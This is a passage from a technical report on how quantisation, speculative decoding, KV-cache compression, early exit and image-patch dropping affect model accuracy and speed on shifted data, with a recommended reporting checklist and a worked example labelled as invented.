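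Compiling the uncompressed π0.5 made it nearly four times as fast on the H100, a larger gain than any quantiser achieved, so speed-ups measured across engines are unreliable. ActQuant's reported speed-up of up to 1.5 times compares a 4-bit model in its own engine with a PyTorch model. ActQuant's versions of π0.5 took 25–37% longer on the H100 than the 16-bit model in the same engine.

Xu and colleagues found a similar result with other kernels and a different GPU, an RTX 4090. Four quantised versions of OpenVLA-OFT used less memory than the 16-bit model (6.1 to 9.0 GiB, down from 15.0) but took longer to generate a sequence of movements (153 to 380 ms, up from 140).

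All these timings are for one request at a time, and larger batches or faster 8-bit kernels could change them. UniVLA should benefit most from smaller weights, because it generates tokens one at a time and spends 88% of its GPU time in its language model. But its quantisation was only simulated, so there are no timings for the quantised version, and it was the policy that lost robustness with every general-purpose 4-bit method.

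### What the released code allows others to check

Bukhari and colleagues also examined the public releases of four quantisation methods for robots in October 2026.

| Method | Low-bit files that can be timed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| ActQuant | yes | LIBERO scores within 0.3 points of those reported |
| QuantVLA | no | code for GR00T only, although the paper also reports π0.5 |
| QVLA | no | code measures sensitivity differently from the paper |
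| HoloQ-VLA | no | π0.5 release quantises 252 of the paper's 414 layers |

The three releases without low-bit files only simulate quantisation. QuantVLA's simulation of GR00T used 10.5 GiB, compared with 6.1 GiB for the original, because it keeps floating-point copies of the weights. The memory savings in the QuantVLA paper are calculated from the number of bits, so running the released code can't confirm them. Bukhari and colleagues inspected HoloQ-VLA's release without running it. They plan to publish LoopQ's code once the paper is accepted.

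## Faster inference without changing the weights

A quantised model does the same arithmetic on every image or token, so shifted data can lower its accuracy but has little effect on its speed. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and save computation in ways that depend on the input. On unfamiliar data, they can make a model slower, less accurate or both.

### How speculative decoding preserves the output

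A language model normally runs once for every token it generates. When it handles few requests at a time, generation is memory-bound, so checking five tokens takes little longer than generating one. Speculative decoding makes use of this. A small draft model generates the next few tokens, and the large target model then calculates its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, give a rule for deciding which drafted tokens to keep. If the draft model samples a token x with probability q(x), and the target model gives it probability p(x), then

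probability of keeping x = min(1, p(x) / q(x))

After rejecting a draft token, speculative decoding discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q), where p and q are the token's probabilities under the target and draft models. It therefore picks only tokens that have a higher probability under the target model than under the draft model.

| Token | Draft q | Target p | Drafted and kept | Added as replacement | Total |
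|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The totals equal the target's probabilities for any two models. The software drafts and keeps each token with probability min(p, q), which falls short of the target's probability p by max(0, p − q). These shortfalls add up to the probability of a rejection (0.20 here), so the replacements fill them exactly. The probability of acceptance is one minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions. In greedy decoding, the software keeps a drafted token only if it is also the target's most probable token.

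In exact arithmetic, a poor draft model therefore wastes time but can't change the distribution of the output. In practice, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that outputs in vLLM could differ even with greedy decoding. They attribute this to the numerical effects that also make ordinary runs vary. At a batch size of 1, answers averaged 737 tokens without speculation and 731 to 750 with it, a smaller difference than changing the batch size alone produced.

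### What a lower acceptance rate costs

If the draft contains γ tokens and the target accepts each with the same probability α, independently of the others, one pass of the target yields on average

tokens per pass = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

This count includes the one token that the target always contributes itself. To get the speed-up, Leviathan and colleagues divide it by 1 + γc, where c is the time for one run of the draft model as a share of the time for one run of the target. The table assumes four drafted tokens (γ = 4) and uses two values of c from Liu and colleagues: 12.5% for a 1-billion-weight model drafting for a 70-billion-weight Llama, and an estimated 37.5% for a 0.6-billion-weight model drafting for an 8-billion-weight Qwen.

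| Acceptance | Tokens per pass | Speed-up at c = 12.5% | Speed-up at c = 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 1.54 | 0.92 |

Speculative decoding loses about a third of its speed on text that lowers the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.6. With the draft model that needs more compute, it is then slower than ordinary decoding, although accuracy stays the same.

The best draft length also depends on the acceptance rate. At c = 12.5%, the formula gives five tokens when acceptance is 0.8 and three when it is 0.6. *APEX* (2026) reports that with EAGLE-3, which drafts using a small trained network attached to the target, lengthening the draft from 4 to 16 tokens cut the average speed-up from 2.35 to 1.37 and raised the share of discarded tokens from 66% to 98%. But with an n-gram method, which copies phrases from earlier text using almost no computation, lengthening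 the draft from 8 to 16 tokens raised the speed-up from 3.59 to 4.22, even though the method discarded more of its drafted tokens.

The formula also assumes that the chip has spare capacity for checking drafts. On a busy server the chip has less, and rejected tokens take time away from other requests. Liu and colleagues tested EAGLE, an earlier version of EAGLE-3, on GSM8K using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They measured a speed-up of 1.73 times at a batch size of 1 but only 1.21 times at 128.

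### Acceptance on different kinds of text

In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) used TinyLlama to draft tokens for a 4-bit Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, on 50 prompts from each of four domains.

| Domain | Acceptance | Drafted tokens accepted per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 56.5% | 1.07 |
| Code | 53.8% | 0.98 |
| Reasoning | 53.2% | 0.96 |
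| Mathematics | 51.8% | 0.91 |

Abdellatif concludes that only chat benefits, because it is the only domain with more than one accepted token per pass. But this count omits the token the target model itself produces, so even mathematics averages 1.91 tokens per pass. Whether that saves time depends on how long drafting takes, which the study does not report separately. The ranking of domains is also uncertain, because the differences are small and the roughly 25,000 drafted tokens in each domain come from only 50 prompts.

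Language can make a larger difference. In *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025) used a small GPT-2 to draft for a larger one and measured acceptance rates of 62.5% on English web text and 54.5% on Japanese. By the formula, those rates give 2.41 and 2.09 tokens per pass with four drafted tokens. They also report that, on a large multilingual set of mathematics problems, a pair of Qwen models gained 60% less speed in Telugu than in English.

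They explain the gap with a bound. Let r_p be the average total variation between the target's probabilities and the true distribution of the text, and r_q the same for the draft model. If the target fits the text at least as well as the draft model does, then

| acceptance − (1 − r_q) | ≤ r_p

When the target model predicts a kind of text well, r_p is small and acceptance depends almost entirely on how well the draft model predicts that text. If both models predict it poorly, the bound constrains acceptance only loosely. They may even make the same mistakes and produce bad answers quickly, so high acceptance is not evidence of quality.

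Sandler and colleagues also trained draft models further, giving most weight to the languages those models fitted worst. This reduced the variance of acceptance between languages by 20% on average without changing the target model.

A long answer can differ from a draft model's training data simply because of its length. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) reports that EAGLE-3 yielded only 1.1 tokens per pass after about 20,000 tokens of output, which is practically no speed-up. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) found no decline over 16,000 tokens of reasoning when the draft was an independent language model. This supports the view that specially trained draft models become less effective on long outputs because they were trained on shorter texts, not because later tokens are harder to predict.

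Artificial prompts can give misleading speeds. Engineers often test servers with random tokens, but Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *SPEED-Bench*, point out that a model may respond to these with a stock reply, which is easy to draft, or seize on one word and write about that, which usually lowers acceptance. They supply real prompts in 11 categories instead. They also note that the time per step depends mainly on the hardware, batch size and input length, not the subject. An evaluator can therefore measure tokens per pass on shifted prompts and estimate

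speed-up = tokens per pass × (time of an ordinary step) / (time of a speculative step)

using step times from other realistic text of the same length.

### Predicting acceptance before deployment

Sampled acceptance is one minus total variation, and token flips also occur at about the rate of total variation, so an evaluator should be able to predict acceptance by running both models over a sample of text. Almeida Felicio tested this in vLLM with two Qwen3 targets, 12 target–draft pairs, and 64 prompts each from GSM8K and a set of Python tasks. For greedy decoding, predictions from total variation were off by 1.1–2.4% on average. Predictions from KL divergence were off by 2.5–5.1% on mathematics and about 18–22% on code, because the conversion factor from other text did not carry over. With random sampling, errors from total variation rose to 1.2–7.7%, while KL divergence did better on mathematics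 but far worse on code.

The predictions assumed independent acceptances and were slightly too high for every pair, because disagreements between the models tend to cluster. Total variation also did not reliably identify the fastest draft model. The model chosen using total variation and a simple estimate of drafting time reached between 85% and 100% of the best measured speed-up.

### Looser acceptance rules

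Some systems keep drafted tokens that the exact rule would reject. This raises acceptance but gives up the exact rule's guarantee, so a data shift can reduce accuracy as well as speed. *Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that one such method, Auto-Judge, kept accepting long drafts on data unlike its training data while its task performance fell rapidly. The same paper found that EAGLE-3, trained on English, had low token acceptance on Korean prompts. With the exact rule, that mismatch would only have slowed generation.

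Looser rules do not always save time either. In one test in *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026), a looser rule increased acceptance by a factor of 1.32 but made answers 1.40 times as long, so the target model needed slightly more passes than with the exact rule. The rules that saved the most passes also lost the most accuracy.

### Compressing the key-value cache

For every token it has processed, a language model stores two sets of numbers per layer, called keys and values, which it uses to compute attention for later tokens. This key-value cache grows with the text and can take up a lot of memory. Engineers shrink it by evicting some tokens' entries or by storing the entries with fewer bits. Eviction is risky because the software has to choose which entries to remove before it has processed the later text. For example, it may remove the entries for a name on page 3 that the model needs to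 answer a question on page 90.

*KVDiagnosis* (2026) tested several methods of compressing the KV cache on 2,600 items. With light compression, four of them scored within 0.3 points of the full cache's 90.0, but they lost between 0.8% and 2.0% of the answers that were right with the full cache. With heavy compression, two eviction methods, TOVA and AdaKV, still scored about 80, while StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, scored 33.3. Storing the cache in 4 bits gave a score of 89.3, but 2 bits gave 14.6.

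The methods also failed on different tasks. StreamingLLM failed mostly on retrieval questions, as expected if it discards the middle of the text. ChunkKV, which keeps or evicts whole passages, did poorly on retrieval among several similar items and on variable tracking. Errors from the quantised cache were spread across a wider range of tasks.

*Verify Before You Fetch* (2026) shows that retrieval can fail abruptly. It tested Qwen3-4B on 32,000-token texts, with the cache reduced by a factor of 8 or 16 using an eviction method called KVzip. The last column shows the paper's own proposal, which adds a 2-bit sketch to KVzip.

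| Task | Full cache | KVzip, 8× | KVzip, 16× | With sketch, 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one item among many similar ones | 100 | 68 | 4 | 100 |
| Find several values for one item | 100 | 81 | 36 | 100 |
| List the most common words | 75.6 | 63.0 | 2.2 | 71.4 |
| Answer questions | 76 | 64 | 34 | 74 |

Compressing the KV cache harms summaries less than answers to specific questions. In *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026), raising the compression ratio from 10% to 90% with the eviction method SnapKV lowered scores on three summarisation tests by 25–31%, and on the question-answering test DuReader by 48%. Eviction may remove the one sentence that a question depends on, which a good summary could have left out anyway.

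Reasoning models have given better results. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) found that methods that evict tokens that receive little attention did well on reasoning tasks and sometimes beat the full cache. With small caches, however, some methods made the models write longer chains of reasoning, which offset part of the saving. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) tested 11 methods and found that models could keep their accuracy while the reasoning that should support their answers got worse.

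Most of these comparisons are between tasks, not between familiar and unfamiliar inputs for the same task. The exception is text length. In *KVDiagnosis*, heavy compression made 46% of previously correct answers wrong on texts of 8,000 tokens and 42% on texts of 16,000, so doubling the length did no extra harm. This may be because the eviction methods kept a quarter of the tokens in both cases, and so kept twice as many from the longer texts.

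Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it for each new token. This saves time but not memory. An entry skipped for one token is still available for the next, so a bad choice may not be permanent, though the method could still miss the passage a question depends on. The experiments above evicted or rounded cache entries, so their figures don't measure how sparse attention behaves on shifted text.

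### Early exit on corrupted images

An early-exit network has extra classifiers attached to some of its intermediate layers. In *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018), the network stops at the first classifier whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so easy images need less computation. A shift in the data can change how many images stop early and how many of those are misclassified.

In the earlier invented example for confidence calibration, fog made answers above the 0.9 confidence threshold rarer and less reliable. If that model is the first exit and stopping there takes 30% of the full computation, fog reduces the share of images that stop early from 80% to 50% and raises average computation from 44% to 65% of the full network's.

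In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) tested early exit on corrupted CIFAR images, using two convolutional networks with six exits each. The networks needed more computation on corrupted images than on clean ones to match the accuracy of their last layer. Early exit improved accuracy by about 1% over running every layer. An ideal rule that always stopped at the first correct exit would have improved accuracy by at least 10% and saved about 40% of the computation.

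The gap between practical rules and the ideal one was about 5% wider on corrupted images than on clean ones. Mehra and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error behind it. In underthinking, the network stops before the first correct exit. In overthinking, it passes a correct exit and stops at a wrong one. Both became more common under corruption. Raising the threshold reduced underthinking but increased overthinking, so it didn't close the gap.

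They trace underthinking mainly to poor confidence calibration, which was worse at every exit on corrupted images. Training with AugMix improved calibration and reduced both kinds of error. But the ideal rule uses the correct label to choose among as many as six predictions, so part of the wider gap may come from lucky guesses at exits that disagree, which no practical rule could exploit. The networks were small and are several years old, so the figures may not apply to vision transformers or language models.

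### Dropping image patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token. Engineers can speed it up by dropping patches that receive little attention or by merging similar ones. If the software always keeps the same share of patches, a foggy image takes as long to process as a clear one, though the model may be less accurate on it.

*When Token Compression Breaks* (2026) tested dropping and merging image patches in segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. Mild reduction lowered accuracy only slightly, but aggressive reduction sharply lowered scores on both clean and corrupted images. Pruning the network's structure while keeping all the patches led to a more gradual decline. Segmentation is a demanding test for patch reduction because the model must still label the parts of the image that were dropped or merged.

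Results for classification are more favourable. Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues (2026) combined dropping tokens with merging them in *Prune-and-Merge*, and report that predictions remained stable under common image transformations. *Rényi Entropy* (2026) kept 70% of the tokens and compared ways of choosing them on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and two sets that include drawings and sketches. Its new criterion improved an existing method on all four, so which tokens are kept matters on shifted data, as well as how many.

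Dropping patches could also help when a model relies on misleading backgrounds. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) mentions preliminary evidence that removing patches with little attention can suppress such cues in corrupted images. But CLIP can also give the background more attention than the object. If a model recognises water birds by the water, removing low-attention patches may keep the water and drop part of the bird. Average accuracy over all images could hide this, because most water birds appear near water. The paper therefore measures accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as water birds photographed on land.

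## What a report should contain

Many of the misleading results described so far came from comparisons that changed something besides the compression, or from averages that hid a drop in performance. Readers can catch these problems only if the report gives enough detail. This form has seven items.

| Item | What to state | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Models | exact files of both models, and any training that separates them | comparing with the wrong baseline, or crediting compression with the effect of retraining |
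| Compression | method, bits or sparsity, layers left alone, calibration data, seed | treating all "4-bit" models as the same |
| Execution | engine and version, kernel, number format, batch size, hardware, image processing | blaming compression for a change of software |
| Accuracy | clean and shifted accuracy, for each condition and severity | missing a loss that an average hides |
| Agreement | answers lost, gained, and changed from one wrong option to another | missing flips that cancel out |
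| Uncertainty | restarts, repeated compressions, paired intervals, a tolerance set in advance | mistaking noise for an effect, or a small test for proof of no loss |
| Cost | peak memory, latency and energy, all measured | claiming savings that exist only on paper |

### Exact files, settings and kernels

A model's name is too vague for the first item. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which describes an industry contest in running trained models quickly, notes that even "ResNet-50" does not identify one particular model. Bukhari and colleagues found that the descriptions released with ActQuant's robot models name a different starting checkpoint from the one used to make the files. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies the exact file.

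The number of bits is also too vague to describe how a model was quantised. According to SemiAnalysis' *Quantization*, a complete recipe has to specify the parts of the model it quantises, the format, the scaling method, the kernel support and the operations that stay at higher precision.

Recording the kernel can take some work. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, one engine could run certain layers with any of three kernels, depending on which software packages were installed. The version in the study did not report which kernel it used, so the researchers added counters to the code to find out.

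All the measurements should come from the same build. EEMBC, an organisation that writes benchmarks for small chips, requires the same firmware for its energy, speed and accuracy scores. For the robot model π0.5, for example, the smallest 4-bit file took up 2.40 GB but ran only on a slow kernel, at 453 ms per call. Faster kernels took 74 to 84 ms with the same two quantisation methods, but needed a 2.70 GB file. A report that quoted 2.40 GB and 74 ms together would be combining figures from different builds.

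Latency also varies with when it is measured and on which GPU, by up to 24% in Bukhari and colleagues' long runs. Krishnamachari recommends shuffling the order of the runs, so that a chip heating up during the day does not slow only one model. He also recommends reporting slow cases, such as the 99th percentile, because an average can hide them.

### Predictions for every item

The report should come with a file of predictions that has one row per test item and condition, listing the item's identifier, the condition and severity, the correct label, and both models' answers and confidences. Readers can then recount the flips, reweight the corruptions to suit their own camera, or recalculate the intervals by resampling photographs. At about 50 bytes per row, the file for 75 corrupted copies of 1,000 photographs takes up less than 4 MB. Calculating KL divergence or total variation requires the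 probability of every class, which would add about 600 MB for two models and 1,000 classes.

For language models, the file should include the full text of each answer so that readers can check the rule that extracts the final answer.

Copyright or privacy may prevent an evaluator from sharing the test items, but the evaluator can often still publish identifiers and predictions. The noise-floor study released the output for every public question. It also tested 27,738 questions from private business data but published only totals for them. It left these results out of its argument because nobody else could reproduce them.

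### An invented report on a 4-bit classifier

Suppose a wildlife reserve uses battery-powered cameras that identify animals. It wants to replace its 16-bit classifier with a 4-bit version to make the batteries last longer. Before testing, it decides to accept a loss of less than 2 points in each condition. The figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | both files published with checksums, no retraining |
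| Compression | round-to-nearest, 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations with ranges fixed from 512 daytime photographs, first and last layers at 16 bits |
| Execution | same engine and camera chip, batch size 1, kernels named, identical saved pixels for both models |
| Repeats | no answers changed in three restarts; night loss of 5.8 to 7.1 points across five calibration samples |
| Peak memory | 96 MB before, 41 MB after |
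| Median latency | 38 ms before, 47 ms after |
| Energy per photograph | 0.21 J before, 0.24 J after |

For the accuracy and agreement results, each photograph comes from a different animal visit, so no visit counts twice. "Lost" and "gained" are numbers of correct answers. Agreement also accounts for changes from one wrong answer to another.

| Condition | Photographs | Baseline | 4-bit | Lost | Gained | Agreement | Loss in points (90% interval) |
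|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, by day | 5,000 | 91.0% | 90.6% | 110 | 90 | 95.4% | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| Rain, by day | 2,000 | 84.0% | 83.3% | 66 | 52 | 93.0% | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| Night | 2,000 | 78.0% | 71.5% | 190 | 60 | 84.0% | 5.2 to 7.8 |

The reserve would install the 4-bit model if it looked only at clean accuracy, where the model loses 0.4 points. The rain results would not change that decision, because the whole interval for the loss lies below the tolerance. But at night the model loses 5.2 points even at the favourable end of the interval. If the cameras take 60% of their photographs at night and the rest on dry days, the expected loss is 4.1 points, about ten times the loss on the clean test.

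The reserve should keep the 16-bit model. The 4-bit model needs less than half the memory but uses 14% more energy per photograph, so it would drain the batteries faster.

If a reserve's cameras had too little memory for the 16-bit model, the engineers could recalibrate the smaller one with a mixture of day and night photographs, because its activation ranges came from daytime photographs and may not suit night ones. They could then test the new version on night photographs that they had not used for calibration.

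### What MLPerf checks

MLPerf's rules already cover much of what a report should contain. Every company in the closed division must run the same model, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Each result lists the hardware and main software and links to the code. Companies that report power measure it for the whole system at the wall. Dell Technologies, writing about an earlier round, explains that the closed division allows quantisation with calibration data but not retraining. A network retrained after pruning therefore belongs in the open division, where companies must state its accuracy but need not reach a target.

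Closed-division targets limit the net loss of accuracy. An older edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* requires ResNet-50 to keep 99% of its 32-bit accuracy of 76.46% on ImageNet, which permits a net loss of 382 correct answers on the 50,000 validation images. In principle, a network could meet this target with 48% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, if gains nearly balanced losses. A good quantised network would flip far fewer, but the target would not distinguish a flip rate of 1% from one of 5%.

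Miro Hodak, co-chair of the MLPerf Inference working group, said that systems using much lower-precision formats still met the accuracy targets (AIwire, 2025). This is useful evidence of quality on those tests, but it doesn't show how many answers changed or how the systems perform on shifted data.

The rules for newer language models are more careful. MLCommons (2026) added OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B in round v6.0, with these targets:

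| Test | Answers per problem | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 3 | 84.68% |

Even with eight answers per problem, AIME is still a small test.

Companies measure speed on a different task, summarising medical articles with little reasoning. MLCommons therefore added two checks. One repeats the science test with the system in the mode used for measuring speed, and the other requires the average length of the summaries to be within 10% of the reference. Neither check scores the content of the summaries, so a system could pass even if its summaries contained more errors.

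The same round allows speculative decoding for one DeepSeek-R1 test. Companies must use DeepSeek's own draft component and may not retrain or quantise it, so they can't tune it to raise the acceptance rate on the test questions. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, another round, v6.1, has since taken place.

How much companies should disclose about their quantisation is disputed. In July 2025, a contributor to the rules, nvashutoshd (2025), proposed an explicit list of required details. Another participant objected that many companies just switch on an engine's "fp8" setting and may not know how it works. The contributor accepted this and noted that the concern also applied to businesses that sell their own quantisation software. The proposal was still open that October. For companies that just switch on a setting, reporting the engine's version and exact settings would help a lot,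 because readers could then look up or rerun the method. A company with a secret method could still publish its model's predictions, which would show the method's effects without revealing how it works.

### Pruning benchmarks, checklists and hosted models

ShrinkBench, a 2020 software library from Davis Blalock and colleagues, standardised pruning experiments. Their accompanying survey of 81 papers found that researchers had used so many different networks, datasets and measures that it was hard to tell which methods worked best. The library supplies common networks, training routines and simple baselines, and encourages researchers to report results at several levels of pruning. Its standard measures are accuracy, size and theoretical speed-up, and do not include accuracy on shifted data, agreement with the unpruned network or measured latency.

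Conference checklists are broader. The one for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covers code, data, experimental settings, error bars, computing resources and limitations. It applies to every kind of paper, so it has no questions about answer flips or kernels, and a paper can satisfy it by reporting only clean accuracy with a careful error bar.

Customers of a hosted model usually can't inspect its files or kernels, but they can compare its outputs with those of the developer's own service. Moonshot AI released the K2 Vendor Verifier for this purpose in 2025, after users noticed differences between companies hosting its Kimi K2 model. It sends the same requests to each host and checks whether the model calls an external tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's service, and whether the calls have a valid format. A host could pass and still give worse answers in ordinary text, or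 change its software after the test.

Some people who publish quantised models already report agreement with the original model. The noise-floor study cites one such test of the larger Clef model, in which the 8-bit version agreed with the original on about 99% of 2,000 decisions and the 4-bit version on 96.9%. The study found no published description that compared these figures with the effect of a restart or a change of kernel.

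### Where to start on a small budget

Evaluators cannot test every possible shift, but they can limit a report's claims to the conditions it covers. Krishnamachari advises researchers to choose their conditions before seeing any results and to report all of them, including those where the method does not help. For a product, the evaluator can take the conditions from records of its use and add rare ones where a mistake would be dangerous.

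The other objection is the amount of work involved. Restarts add little, as the noise-floor study needed less than a tenth of its questions for them. Shifted tests take more work because they need labels, and robot tests take more because they need many episodes. Bukhari and colleagues saved time by using only 252 shifted tasks to compare GPUs, but with so few tasks they could confirm only losses of about 5 points or more.

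An evaluator with little money should begin by running the original and compressed models on unlabelled inputs from the intended use and measuring how often they agree in each condition. Compression can't reduce accuracy on inputs where the models give the same answer, so the loss of accuracy can't exceed the share of inputs on which they disagree. If a loss of up to 2 points is acceptable, the evaluator doesn't need labels for a condition with 1% disagreement, provided the sample is large enough. For example, 20 disagreements in 2,000 photographs imply a true disagreement rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

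Conditions with more disagreement need a labelled test, but the evaluator can measure the change in accuracy by labelling only the inputs on which the models differ. In the reserve's night test, the models differ on 320 of the 2,000 photographs. These include all 190 losses and 60 gains, so they give the same 6.5-point loss as the full set. The people who label them should not know which model gave which answer. To estimate either model's accuracy, the evaluator also needs labels for a random sample of the other photographs.

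Public test sets are a poor substitute for inputs from the intended use. The noise-floor study examined a system that passes uncertain decisions from a compressed model to the original. On public tasks, the system reached 99.5–99.7% agreement by passing on 17–18% of decisions, but on private business data it had to pass on 26–30%.

Measuring agreement between the original and compressed models first can miss several kinds of failure. Both models may make the same mistakes in identifying animals in fog, so they agree perfectly but their answers are useless. Compression may also leave the answers unchanged but make the model overconfident, so that a system stops passing doubtful cases to a person. And the models may disagree on only 1% of all photographs but on half of those showing a rare species, so the evaluator should check agreement separately for each predicted species and each condition.

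The amount of disagreement is also a poor guide to which compressed model is worse. One test of the smaller Clef model included out-of-scope requests, which fell outside the categories it was meant to handle. The 4-bit versions changed 2.0–2.6% of their answers to these requests and only 0.2% of their answers to ordinary ones. But the changes went in both directions, and the share of out-of-scope requests that the model recognised did not measurably fall. That share fell by 0.66 points in the 8-bit FP8 version, even though it changed fewer answers over the whole test set. An evaluator relying on agreement would have correctly focused on out-of-scope requests but suspected the 4-bit versions instead of the FP8 one.

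The limit on accuracy loss applies only when each input has one final answer. Small differences in individual tokens or robot movements can build up, so the evaluator has to compare complete answers for language models and run complete tasks for robot models.
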